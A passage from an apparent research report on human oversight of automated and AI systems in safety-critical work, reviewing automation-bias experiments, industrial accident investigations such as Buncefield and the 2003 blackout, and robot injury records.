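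People with the more automated version took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the conflicts it missed, but they resolved about the same share of those conflicts and raised fewer false alarms. A 12-second delay could matter a great deal with two aircraft on converging paths, but would make little difference to a dosing fault with a process safety time of 12 minutes.

Participants also rated their own workload and fatigue every three minutes. When someone's workload rose by one point on a ten-point scale, they were 1.75 times less likely to resolve a missed conflict, and when their fatigue rose by one point, they were 1.4 times less likely. This seems to support using such ratings to decide when an operator needs relief, but an earlier experiment by the same group found no effect of workload. When people's trust in the automation rose, they responded more slowly in the earlier experiment but resolved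 more of the missed conflicts in the newer one. Until researchers can explain these differences, a control room manager has no sound basis for treating high trust as a warning sign.

### AI support in simulated control rooms

The European project Collaborative Intelligence for Safety-Critical Systems has tested AI support in a simulated formaldehyde plant. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 92 volunteers in four groups, and analyses data from 87 of them. Most were master's students in chemical engineering, and some were staff who knew the process. The first group had ordinary alarms and paper procedures. The second had alarms ranked by priority, and the third also had procedures on screen. The fourth had all of this plus an AI that detected faults early, explained their likely consequences and gave a shortened list of steps.

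Every participant faced three faults. In two, the pressure in a storage tank began to fall. The third was a cooling fault that threatened to overheat the reactor and set off an alarm flood. The participant couldn't repair the cooling from the control room, so they had to keep the reactor safe for 18 minutes until a colleague could fix the fault on site.

People with AI support reacted to both tank faults and recovered from them considerably faster than people with only on-screen procedures. During the alarm flood, they acknowledged more alarms but did no better on any other measure. The AI did not significantly reduce the error rate for any of the three faults. Each of these two groups had only 21 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate improvement.

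Ranking the alarms by priority did reduce errors during the flood. If ranking had no effect, a difference that large would arise by chance about three times in 100. Amazu and colleagues made nearly 100 such comparisons, so a few would look convincing by chance. Still, several measures of how people handled the flood changed together, which makes the result more believable. A plant with too many alarms might therefore do well to fix them before buying an AI to help people cope with them.

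*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) compared 47 participants in the same simulated plant. All had on-screen procedures, and about half also had the AI. Those with the AI were faster and reported less workload, but both groups recovered the plant about equally well. According to the abstract, the AI increased situational awareness, meaning people's grasp of what the plant was doing. But the group comparison in the preprint shows lower awareness with the AI, and the published article warns of lower awareness and over-reliance.

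The experimenters also treated the AI's suggested settings as optimal throughout, so the results show how people respond to good advice but not whether they would have caught bad advice. An operator who has learned to act on a suggestion within seconds may apply a wrong setting just as quickly.

Experiments in nuclear control have had similar limits. Abbas and colleagues describe a 2012 experiment by Hsieh and colleagues, in which 32 graduate students had to identify the right procedure for an abnormal event. A support system cut both their errors and their decision time by 25 per cent. The system wasn't the kind of AI used today, and the students weren't plant operators, although they had similar backgrounds to new ones.

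Researchers have prepared more tests for power grids and railways than they have reported. The European project AI4REALNET, which also covers air traffic, runs until March 2027. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, an official progress report to September 2025, lists 12 test scenarios and 62 performance measures, including some for workload and trust, but gives no results from operators. Bessa (2026) said in *AINETUS* that the project would combine its software components at the French grid operator RTE in April 2026. *German version of subjective methods for measuring activation, mental workload, and attention* notes that there is still no standard method for evaluating the assistance systems that grid controllers already use.

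### Explanations and displayed uncertainty

Developers often propose explanations as a remedy for automation bias. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) showed air traffic controllers two types of AI agent at work in simulated exercises. The controllers found the techniques for revealing the agents' decisions helpful "to some extent" and considered this transparency essential for trust. These findings are preliminary and based on controllers' opinions, so they don't show whether explanations helped anyone catch an error.

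Trusting an AI more can make people worse at detecting its errors. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. An explanation helps only if it gives the person something they can check. An operator can check "the river is clear" by looking at the river, but a list of the model's most influential inputs may sound convincing without giving the operator anything to check.

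Displaying the aid's uncertainty has produced better results, at least in one test with professionals. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) trained 30 instructor pilots to use an aid for handling ice on an aircraft. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the others also saw its changing confidence in its advice. The pilots with this display stalled less often and were more likely to reverse their first response when that response wasn't working. Such a display is quick to read, but it helps only if the aid is less confident when its advice is wrong. A model may give wrong advice with high confidence in conditions outside its training data.

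### Making people check

Another approach is to make people think before they accept advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, gave 199 online participants an AI that advised on healthier meals. Some had to decide for themselves before they saw the advice, some had to wait for it and others had to ask for it. Taken together, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but did not eliminate it. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most.

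This approach takes time. If the invented waterworks sets a dose every five minutes and the operator needs two minutes to form a view, checking every dose would fill 40 per cent of the shift. Checking only the most unusual dose in every 20 would take 2 per cent, but a wrong dose that looked ordinary would get through.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants reviewed an AI's suggested labels. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions if doing so took extra effort or if they had a favourable view of AI. Many approval screens create the same problem by requiring one click to accept a suggestion but a form to reject it. Making both equally easy would take operators no extra time.

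Planted faults give people practice at catching errors. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, had 24 participants run a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the aid fail during training checked its later advice more thoroughly, although not completely. Airport screeners already get similar practice on the job from software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. A waterworks could add false recommendations to a training copy of its control screen. If it used the live screen instead, it would need a reliable way to keep a false dose from reaching the pump, and staff would lose some time to each planted fault.

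Holding people accountable has a weaker record. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested airline pilots used to highly automated cockpits and found that imposing accountability had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but the researchers noticed this pattern only afterwards. Conscientious pilots might both feel accountable and check more, so the result doesn't show that a manager can produce the same behaviour with a new rule. Some pilots also remembered seeing confirming signs that had never appeared, so incident investigators have reason to use logs as well as interviews.

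Managers can also change the job itself. In workshops that Faas and colleagues held on overseeing an AI grader, participants wanted, among other things, to contribute something meaningful. The researchers linked these wishes to a theory that good work is stimulating, allows mastery and autonomy, involves other people and makes tolerable demands. The workshops had only 12 participants and no comparison group, so they provide ideas to test but no estimate of how well those ideas would work.

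### Why experiments may understate failure at work

Automation faults are far more common in simulators than in most workplaces. In Griffiths and colleagues' simulation, the automation missed a conflict about once every 15 minutes. *Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer* used another air traffic simulation, in which a session lasted 24 minutes and the automation malfunctioned during the last eight.

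Rarity alone makes people miss more of what they are looking for. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images resembling baggage X-rays. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in 100 did. A later experiment by Wolfe and colleagues found the same pattern in newly trained airport screeners. Planted faults may help partly because they make faults less rare.

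Short sessions also can't capture habits that take months to form. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithms that assist people. Only 51 of them, or 18.6 per cent, dealt with the possibility that people change their behaviour as they get used to the algorithm. Wang and Baiocchi divide the total effect of an aid into two parts:

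total effect = immediate effect + habituation effect

Suppose operators without AI catch 60 of 100 dosing errors. First-time users of the AI catch 75, but operators who have used it for a year catch only 55, because they no longer look at anything it doesn't flag. The immediate effect is +15, the habituation effect is −20 and the total effect is −5. A one-day experiment would find only the gain of 15. Habituation can also help, if people learn when the AI tends to be wrong.

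Wang and Baiocchi also define a skilling effect, which compares people who lose the aid after using it with people who never had it. This is the relevant figure when people must take over manually, but a single session can't show long-term skill loss.

To measure all these effects, they propose a trial in which some people always have the aid, some never do, and the rest start or stop using it at different times. A utility with many plants could build part of this trial into a staged release, because the plants would already be starting on different dates. To run the full trial, it would also have to withdraw the AI from some plants temporarily, which managers may be reluctant to do once staff depend on it.

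### Why trained teams may do better

Volunteers have little reason to take care. Griffiths and colleagues paid a bonus of 5 to 20 Australian dollars for good performance, whereas a controller's mistake could kill people. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine used online workers with no stake or expertise in the task, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence of bias was much weaker or absent when experts worked on tasks like their own.

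*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared participants from the US Military Academy with the general public and found the military group less susceptible to automation bias. The paper suggests that training in decision-making and in AI can reduce this bias. However, the academy selects its students, so they may have differed from the public before any training.

The benefit of working in a team is less clear. Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000), in *Automation Bias and Errors*, found that pairs of students missed unannounced events (omission errors) and followed wrong instructions (commission errors) as often as individuals did. Training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. A real crew may do better than two students because it has practised together and has defined roles.

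The case for trained staff is strongest when tasks are familiar and feedback is frequent. It is weaker in a plant where the AI almost never fails, because staff there mostly see the AI being right. The screeners' results also suggest that even trained people miss more problems when problems are rare.

Better evidence would have to come from qualified operators, who are hard to recruit. *Real-Time Fatigue Monitoring Using sEMG and HRV Sensors for Industrial Operators*, a study of nuclear control work, used 23 male college students because licensed operators were too busy with shifts and training. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* tested trained military operators, but they were available only for a limited period. The researchers tested alert operators with and without the automated aid, but tested tired operators only with it, so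 they relied on earlier research to judge how tired operators perform without the aid.

Air traffic control may offer a way round this problem, because controllers already train and take tests on simulators. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) argue that academic simulations often fail to match the complexity of real operations. They instead test AI agents on a training course certified by the regulator, and the instructors who assess human trainees judge the results. This tests the AI's own performance, not how well a person supervises it. But if instructors added AI errors to the same exercises, they could measure how many errors qualified controllers catch, and how quickly, during training the controllers already have to do.

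## Accident investigations from earlier automation

Accident investigators can study failures too dangerous or expensive to stage in an experiment. They collect alarm logs, recorded phone calls and faulty software, and can often establish what people saw minute by minute. The five failures in this section happened between 1994 and 2024, and no investigator attributed any of them to a learned model.

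### Too many alarms at Milford Haven

On 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disrupted the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. Staff shut down most of the affected units but kept one running, a cracking unit that breaks heavy oil into lighter products. About five hours later, 20 tonnes of flammable hydrocarbons escaped and exploded.

The UK Health and Safety Executive's investigation report, *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, explains that liquid kept flowing into a vessel whose outlet valve had closed, while the control system showed the valve as open. When the vessel was full, the liquid escaped into pipework that couldn't withstand it, and a pipe failed.

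The operators had no screen that gave an overview of the process, which might have shown them that more liquid was entering the vessel than leaving it. HSE investigators counted 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds, for two operators to deal with. HSE concluded that the number of alarms made the operators' response less effective, but also that staff had tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. Their best chance to prevent the explosion therefore came well before those 11 minutes. The investigators also blamed poor maintenance and a change to the plant whose consequences nobody had assessed.

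Industry later set limits on alarm rates. The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA) published its guide *Alarm Systems*, known as EEMUA 191, in 1999 and a fourth edition in 2024. The International Society of Automation published a standard, ISA-18.2, in 2009. According to the automation supplier ABB, EEMUA 191 sets a benchmark of less than one alarm every ten minutes in steady operation and fewer than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) draws on both documents to define an alarm flood, which typically starts when an operator receives more than ten alarms in ten minutes and ends when the rate falls below five in ten minutes. The alarm rate at Milford Haven was 25 times the threshold for the start of a flood.

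Average alarm rates can hide a flood of alarms. Emerson, another supplier, lists a typical target of fewer than 288 alarms per operator per day. If the 275 alarms at Milford Haven had been the only ones that day, the plant would have met this target. Emerson also gives a target of less than 1 per cent of the time spent in flood, and over a month this flood would have taken up far less than that. Only a limit on the number of alarms in the worst ten minutes would have exposed the problem.

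The limits leave little room for extra alarms from AI. The utility in the earlier example, with 50 models and a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, would receive 72 false alarms a day, or one every 20 minutes. If they all went to one operator, they alone would use up half of EEMUA's allowance for steady operation.

### A silent alarm system in Ohio

The blackout of 14 August 2003 cut power to 50 million people in the United States and Canada, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*. In the timeline from the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, the failure began with too few alarms at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility whose control room relied on software to signal any important change on the grid.

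| Time | What happened | What the control room did or knew |
|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | The alarm program stalled | Operators received no more alarms and were unaware that the alarm system had failed |
| 14:32 | A neighbouring utility phoned to say that a shared line had briefly disconnected | The operator had no alarm for this and dismissed the report |
| 14:54 | The backup server failed, 13 minutes after the main one | Computer support staff received an automatic page but didn't tell the operators |
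| 15:05 | A major line touched a tree and disconnected | Operators didn't notice |
| 15:08 | Support staff restarted the main server | Their checks found everything running, but the alarms were still frozen |
| 15:32 | A second major line touched a tree and disconnected | Operators received no alarm |
| 15:42 | A third major line had just disconnected | An operator told support staff that the alarms weren't working |
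| 15:46 | Cutting off some customers might already have been too late to prevent the blackout | Operators had begun to realise that the grid was in danger |
| 16:06 | The failure began to spread uncontrollably | |

The rest of the control system was still collecting valid readings, so an operator who knew the alarms had failed could have checked the screens one by one. This would have been slow, because with both servers down, a screen that normally refreshed every one to three seconds could take 59 seconds. The pens on some paper charts kept drawing the last valid reading as a flat line, and the Task Force found no sign that anyone noticed.

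The backup server didn't help because it took over the alarm program in its stalled state. The restart didn't help either, because support staff checked that the programs were running but didn't ask the operators whether alarms were reaching them. A better check would have been to create a harmless test alarm and wait for an operator to confirm it. FirstEnergy also had nothing to warn operators that the alarm system itself had failed. A separate device could have done this by sounding a buzzer if a minute passed without a test signal.

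The regional grid coordinator, MISO, should have been a second line of defence. It used a program called a state estimator, which combined readings from the grid with a mathematical model to estimate the condition of each power line. An analyst switched off the program's automatic schedule to fix a problem, got a good result, then forgot to switch the schedule back on and went to lunch. MISO discovered this at about 14:40, but the program then failed again because it had the wrong status for a line in southern Ohio. It did not return to full automatic operation until 16:04.

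By 15:46, the only remedy left was to cut off at least 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron, and nobody attempted it. In *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), the North American Electric Reliability Council refused to list "the alarm processor failed" as a cause. It blamed what the responsible people and organisations decided or failed to do. This is a useful correction, because FirstEnergy could have trimmed its trees and set up a warning for failed alarms long before that afternoon. But it would be unfair to blame only the operators on duty, whose tools gave them a false picture.

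### Two broken safeguards at Buncefield

The Buncefield fuel depot, north of London, had two protections against overfilling a tank. A gauge measured the fuel level, displayed it in the control room and triggered three alarms as the level rose. If these failed, an independent switch near the top of the tank was meant to sound a final alarm and close the valves on the incoming pipelines automatically.

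The Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, a report by the UK's safety and environmental regulators, explains that the gauge on Tank 912 at the Buncefield fuel depot stuck at 03:05 on 11 December 2005, while petrol was still flowing in. All three alarms depended on that gauge, so none sounded. The tank began to overflow by 05:37, and a cloud of vapour exploded soon after 06:01. The explosion injured over 40 people, and the fire burned for five days.

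The switch had a test lever, and a padlock was supposed to hold the lever in its working position after each test. If the lever dropped, it disabled the switch. The contractor that installed the switch apparently thought the padlock was there to prevent tampering and didn't fit it. Depot staff tested the switch periodically, but without a padlock they could leave it disabled after a test. More frequent tests, a common remedy for hidden faults, would not have solved this problem.

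Supervisors had two and a half hours to notice that the displayed level was no longer rising. But the control room had a single screen for the gauges, and the window for Tank 912 was behind several others. The supervisors also could not see how fast fuel was arriving through that pipeline, so they could not easily compare the flow with the level. Even if they had noticed, the red emergency stop button on the screen would have done nothing, because nobody had ever connected it. The button was an example of what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option. To stop that pipeline, the supervisors would have had to phone another terminal or use a manual call point on a neighbouring site.

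An alarm that compared the expected change in level with the measured one could have detected the stuck gauge. The Competent Authority reports that later versions of the gauging system had such an alarm. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre reports that the installed system already had one, but that staff had not been using it properly and it was apparently set up incorrectly for Tank 912. On either account, the depot had no working alarm of this type.

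Two independent safeguards should make an accident very unlikely. If a gauge sticks at a dangerous moment in one delivery out of 50 and a switch fails one time in 100, both will fail together in one delivery out of 5,000. But if the switch is disabled, the chance rises to one in 50, and staff who trust the switch may see little reason to repair the gauge quickly. The gauge on Tank 912 had stuck 14 times in about three months. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it and letting it settle, and they didn't always record the fault.

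The same contractor maintained the gauge and installed the switch, and the same managers failed to monitor either. This was not a common-cause failure in the narrow sense, because the two devices had different technical faults. But the Competent Authority found that each unreliable safeguard had made the depot more dependent on the other. An operator that adds a second AI to check the first could create a similar weakness if one supplier maintains both and nobody at the site tests them.

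### Why two corrections failed

At Knight Capital in 2012 and CrowdStrike in 2024, people found the fault and tried to undo it. Both cases show how a rollback can restore software without getting the system working again.

Knight, a US trading firm, used an automatic program to split customers' share orders into smaller ones and send them to the market. In July 2012, it installed new code on the program's servers, but a technician missed one of the eight. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US financial regulator, this mattered because the new code reused a flag, a marker attached to a share order, that had once activated an old function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had left it on the servers. In 2005, the firm moved the code that signalled to Power Peg when an order was complete, and didn't retest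 the function.

When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag activated Power Peg, which kept sending orders without checking whether it had already bought or sold enough. Knight had installed the code in stages, but the fault couldn't appear until the trading scheme that used the flag started that day.

Senior staff saw the unwanted shares accumulating as soon as the market opened. Their monitoring tool did not show each account's limit and could not stop trading when an account exceeded it. While searching for the cause, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. This restored the old code, but orders now carried the flag, so those servers began to run Power Peg too.

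Knight stopped the orders after about 45 minutes and eventually lost over $460 million. Disconnecting the program from the market would have limited the loss, even before anyone understood the fault. The SEC concluded that technical staff needed clear guidance on when to do this. It also criticised Knight for having no control that compared the orders entering the program with those leaving it. Even a crude comparison would have detected the fault, because the program turned 212 customer orders into millions.

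On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out an update to its security software, which runs deep inside Windows. The update made the software try to read a 21st piece of data when the program supplied only 20, which crashed the computer. About 8.5 million devices crashed and restarted repeatedly, disrupting hospitals and airlines, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. The company's rollback failed because it could not reach many of the machines that needed it.

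CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that the program that validated updates also assumed there would be 21 pieces of data, so it approved the faulty file. Like Ohio's backup server, this safeguard had the same fault it was supposed to protect against. Earlier tests had used a setting that accepted any value in the 21st field, so the software had never needed to read it.

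Withdrawing the update protected computers that had not yet crashed. But a crashed computer still had the faulty file on its disk, and the security software loaded early each time the machine started, so it would usually crash again before it could download a correction. Staff often had to start each machine in a recovery mode and delete the file by hand. CrowdStrike reports that about 99 per cent of the usual number of Windows machines were back online by 29 July, ten days after the update.

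CrowdStrike has since introduced staged releases for these updates and given customers more control over when they receive them. The company investigated its own failure, so it has an interest in how the failure is described, although it also hired two outside firms to review the code. Its report explains the technical fault in enough detail for other engineers to check, but is less informative about management. It says that each update should have a staged release, but not why the company had been sending updates out without one. CrowdStrike's product contains AI, but the company says the faulty update was separate from it.

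### How much time people had

In three of the cases, investigators recorded an early sign of trouble and a later point when harm began or became hard to prevent.

| Case | Early sign | Harm began or became hard to prevent | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio | First major line disconnected, 15:05 | Cutting demand might no longer work, 15:46 | 41 minutes |
| Buncefield | Gauge stuck, 03:05 | Tank overflowed, 05:37 | 2 hours 32 minutes |
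| Knight Capital | First automatic e-mail about the error, 08:01 | Market opened, 09:30 | 89 minutes |

These periods are all much longer than the 12-minute process safety time in the waterworks example. People were unaware of the fault for most or all of that time, so faster decisions would have helped little. This supports Leveson's emphasis on feedback more than it supports training people to react quickly.

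But the early signs are much easier to recognise afterwards. Before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 e-mails with the error "Power Peg disabled". An investigator can see that this points directly to the fault, but a busy employee might have taken it as good news, since Knight had stopped using Power Peg nine years earlier. The firm had not designed the e-mails as alerts, and staff didn't usually read such messages when they arrived. Similarly, a supervisor at Buncefield who had seen the gauge stick many times without an accident had learned to treat the sticking as a nuisance.

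Investigators also choose cases because they ended badly. FirstEnergy's alarm program had failed before, and staff had apparently coped, but failures like that rarely get a long official report. Without a count of them, readers can't tell from the blackout how often a silent alarm failure leads to disaster.

An investigation's purpose affects how far its findings can be relied on. Much of the evidence behind the Buncefield report went before a criminal court, where companies pleaded guilty or were convicted. Knight agreed to pay $12 million, according to the SEC, but settled without admitting or denying the findings, so no court tested them. The SEC was also looking for breaches of a specific market access rule, which may explain why its order concentrates on missing controls and procedures.

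On the whole, these investigations do not support the idea that such accidents are inevitable. The Competent Authority says that Buncefield produced no new lessons about preventing major accidents, only reminders of old ones, and NERC considered the causes of the blackout preventable. The CrowdStrike failure fits Perrow's theory better, because several small mistakes were harmless until one update combined them. But a staged release could have limited the damage even if no one had foreseen the combination.

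### What carries over to AI

Alarm floods, silent monitors, linked safeguards and incomplete rollbacks all occurred in systems without machine learning. An operator that installs AI will still face them, and can use these cases to design drills. For instance, a waterworks could stop its drift monitor without telling the shift crew and time how long they take to notice, while a supervisor watches the water. On a test system, it could also roll back the dosing model but leave the new settings in place, to see whether the old model misreads them.

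The cases are a poor guide to drift. A stuck gauge or a missing server is a distinct fault that begins at a particular moment, and anyone who looks in the right place can see it. A dosing model that drifts may propose 38 milligrams one month and 35 the next when the correct dose for the river water is 40. Each dose looks reasonable, and there may be no moment when the model stopped working.

MISO's state estimator comes closest to a learned model facing conditions unlike its training data, because its model of the grid no longer matched the real one. But the program reported a large error and later failed to reach a solution, so staff could look for the line whose status was wrong and correct it. A learned model usually produces an answer even in such conditions, so the operator may get no warning.

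The investigators could also trace each failure to something specific, such as a missing padlock or a program that supplied 20 pieces of data instead of 21, which they might not be able to do with AI. That made some repairs simple. The manufacturer of the Buncefield switch added a pin to stop the lever from dropping. If a learned model sets a bad dose, engineers may be able to reproduce the error without finding any single part to fix. They can retrain the model, but that may also change doses that were previously correct, so they would have to retest it on conditions it used to handle well.

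## Injury records and plant trials in factories

Injury records cover the many accidents that never get a long official investigation. They show what workers were doing when a robot hurt them, but usually in a few sentences or codes. Developers who run trials of AI in plant control report in detail what went well, but say much less about faults.

### What people were doing when robots injured them

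*Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* (Lee, Shin and Lim, 2021) analysed 369 accidents in South Korea from 2009 to 2019. Robots trapped or crushed the worker in 191 cases and struck the worker in 134. Of the accidents, 43 per cent happened during maintenance, 11 per cent during installation or preparation, and 46 per cent during operation. Those during operation also involved abnormal tasks, such as removing debris without properly stopping the robot.

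US researchers have used several different records.

| Study and record | Period | Cases | Work under way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues: Korean accident reports | 2009–2019 | 369 accidents | 43% maintenance, 11% installation or preparation, 46% operation |
| Layne: US census of workplace deaths | 1992–2017 | 41 deaths | 24 during maintenance |
| Sanders and colleagues: US severe-injury reports | 2015–2022 | 77 accidents | Maintenance and adjustment recur |
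| Suresh and colleagues: Ohio compensation claims | 2001–2020 | 1,076 claims | Not coded; the robot had power in at least 522 |

*Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) reports 41 deaths. In 32 of them, the robot was moving under its own power when it hit the worker. Records described the worker's task in 17 of the 24 deaths during maintenance, and 12 of those 17 workers were clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault.

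The share of death records that mention maintenance rose from 8 of 19 before 2005 to 16 of 22 afterwards. The rise may reflect fuller records rather than more dangerous maintenance, because from 2011 officials had much more space in the census to describe each death. Some of the workers who died earlier may have been doing maintenance that nobody wrote down.

Maintenance workers are not necessarily careless either. A conventional cell keeps people out while the robot is producing, so most of the time people spend within the robot's reach goes to maintenance or repairs. Nobody has recorded the hours worked around robots, but if maintenance made up 5 per cent of them, Layne's figures would make it about 27 times as deadly per hour as other work.

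*Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) covers 77 robot accidents, drawn from the reports that employers send to the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) after severe injuries. Fixed robots caused 54 of the accidents, and the injuries were mainly finger amputations and fractures. Mobile robots caused the other 23, mostly breaking legs and feet. Employers must report every amputation but not every broken finger, so amputations are bound to be prominent in these records.

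Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, found that 85 per cent of claims were for less serious injuries that required only medical care or at most a week off work. About a fifth came from overexertion, such as lifting parts for a robot, and better collision detection would not have prevented those.

### Direct causes and restarts

Lee and colleagues attributed 237 of the Korean accidents to unsafe behaviour and 132 to unsafe conditions. The largest group, 148 cases, was "access to dangerous places or parts". This category describes where the worker was, but not why the robot could still move or why the guarding didn't keep the worker out. The study also links such behaviour to haste, heavy workloads and tight deadlines. That is plausible, but a manager who read only the first classification might order more training when the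 cell needed a better gate.

Many of the deaths involve a restart. In March 2018, a 63-year-old worker adjusted a sensor in a US robot cell and asked the operator to restart the equipment. According to *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm*, The Machine Record's summary of the OSHA record, the worker watched the robots complete two cycles without trouble, then entered during the third, when a robot came down on the worker's head.

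In December 2024, an 18-year-old technician entered a robot enclosure to clean a sensor, and the entrance sensors stopped the robot. SAFTENG's *Relied on Robot Cage Door Interlock* reports that a coworker who didn't know anyone was inside then reset the machine from the control panel, and the robot killed the technician. OSHA's *Technical Manual* describes an accident in which a service worker cleaned the reflector of a light-beam sensor, the sensor began working again, and its signal made the robot resume operating.

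All three workers were attending to a sensor. Adding cameras for an AI model creates more lenses to clean and adjust, although workers may enter the cell less often if the model causes fewer jams. The 2018 death also suggests a problem specific to learned control. A worker who watches two cycles can learn something about a robot that repeats a fixed program, but much less about one that chooses a new path for every part.

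People also bypass safeguards on purpose. In 1981, the Japanese maintenance worker Kenji Urada climbed over a safety fence that would have cut the robot's power if he had opened it. *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026) adds that his colleagues did not know how to stop the robot. *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* (Hamrikova, Hartmann and colleagues, 2026) lists the causes identified in the 77 severe US accidents. They include guards that were inadequate or easy to bypass, failures to isolate the power during maintenance, and collision detection that could not pick out a single limb.

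### What the records leave out

Most of these records do not show whether AI was present. Suresh and colleagues classified each robot by whether it moved around, worked with people, stood in a cage and had power, but not by how its software worked. The injury codes in the US census do not single out robots, so Layne had to search the written descriptions for words such as "robot" and "driverless". OSHA's *Accident Search Results* has no column for AI either. The records therefore cannot show whether AI makes robots safer or more dangerous. They are mainly evidence about automation without AI, since most of Layne's cases appeared to involve traditional industrial robots.

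Keyword searches are also a crude way to count robot deaths. OSHA's results for "robot" include an employee who died of natural causes. *Robot Safety, Everything But Routine* (Anandan, 2015) reports 27 deaths from a search of OSHA incidents over the 30 years to 2013, whereas Layne found 41 over 26 years in the census. By either count, robot deaths are rare compared with the 4,585 workplace deaths in the United States in 2013 alone.

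Nobody can turn the counts into rates without knowing the number of robots or the hours worked near them. Ohio's annual claims fell by 51 per cent between 2001 and 2020, and Suresh and colleagues suggest that better safety standards may have helped. But they had no reliable employee counts, and the state scheme leaves out most very large employers, which tend to insure themselves. Lee and colleagues state that Korea has more than twice as many robot accidents as other OECD countries. Korea also has more robots per factory worker than any other country, so the comparison does not show that people use robots less carefully there.

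Some categories are misleading too. Suresh and colleagues put 76 per cent of the Ohio claims under collaborative work with a robot, but this doesn't mean that robots designed to work beside people caused three-quarters of the injuries. They used the label for applications such as welding, assembly and material handling, and their records start in 2001, when robots of that kind hardly existed. It would be more useful to know whether the robot stood in a cage, but 55 per cent of the claims did not contain enough information to tell.

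### How people oversee a robot cell

In a conventional robot cell, a fence keeps people away from the robot. An interlock stops the robot when someone opens the gate, and light curtains or laser scanners can stop it when someone enters where there is no gate. These devices work without anyone watching. People oversee the cell by deciding where to put them, testing them and controlling who may restart the robot.

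An interlock stops the robot but may not keep it stopped, as the 2024 death shows. US rules therefore require lockout during maintenance. The worker isolates the power and other sources of energy, such as compressed air, and fits a personal padlock to the isolating switch. Nobody can restart the machine from the control panel until that worker comes out and removes the lock. This protects the worker even if a colleague makes a mistake or a camera fails to detect them.

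Some jobs, such as teaching the robot a new movement, need it to have power. For these, the worker puts the robot in manual mode, which limits its speed to 250 millimetres a second, and carries a control with an enabling switch. The robot moves only while the worker holds the switch in its middle position, so letting go or squeezing harder in alarm stops it.

Where people and robots share a space, engineers can use speed and separation monitoring. Sensors measure how close a person is, and the robot slows down and then stops before contact. A simple estimate of the distance it needs is:

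distance = (speed of person + speed of robot) × time to detect and stop + margin

If a worker walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres a second, the robot moves towards the worker at 1 metre a second, and detection and stopping take half a second, the gap between them shrinks by 1.3 metres before the robot stops. An added margin has to cover measurement errors and an outstretched arm. Slowing the robot reduces the distance needed, but OSHA points out that a separate safety function then has to check that the robot stays below the lower speed.

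Power and force limiting allows a robot to touch a person but keeps the contact too gentle to injure. The permitted force depends on the part of the body and on whether the person can move away. A push that moves a free hand aside could crush a hand pinned against a table. The tool also affects the risk. Hamrikova and colleagues describe experiments by the German Aerospace Center in which a lightweight robot without collision detection drove sharp tools deep into soft tissue. Once the researchers limited the robot's force and speed, they saw no injuries.

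After installation, the employer must make sure nobody has weakened the safeguards. OSHA suggests comparing checksums, short codes calculated from the safety settings, with those from the last inspection. The checksum changes if someone has raised a speed limit. It would not reveal an update to a separate AI model that chooses the robot's movements, so an inspector would need to record the model version too.

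### ISO 10218:2025

In 2025, ISO published a new edition of ISO 10218, its main standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot and part 2 covers its installation with tools and other equipment. According to Hamrikova and colleagues, the new edition drops the term "collaborative robot". Only an application can be collaborative, and only after someone has verified and validated it for that use.

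A robot with force limits may be safe when handing over a cardboard box but dangerous when holding a knife. In Moscow, a robot broke a seven-year-old's finger during a chess game. The supplier said the robot had force limiting and should have stopped on contact. Hamrikova and colleagues report that the installers had used a rigid gripper, fitted no sensors to detect people and assessed the risks inadequately.

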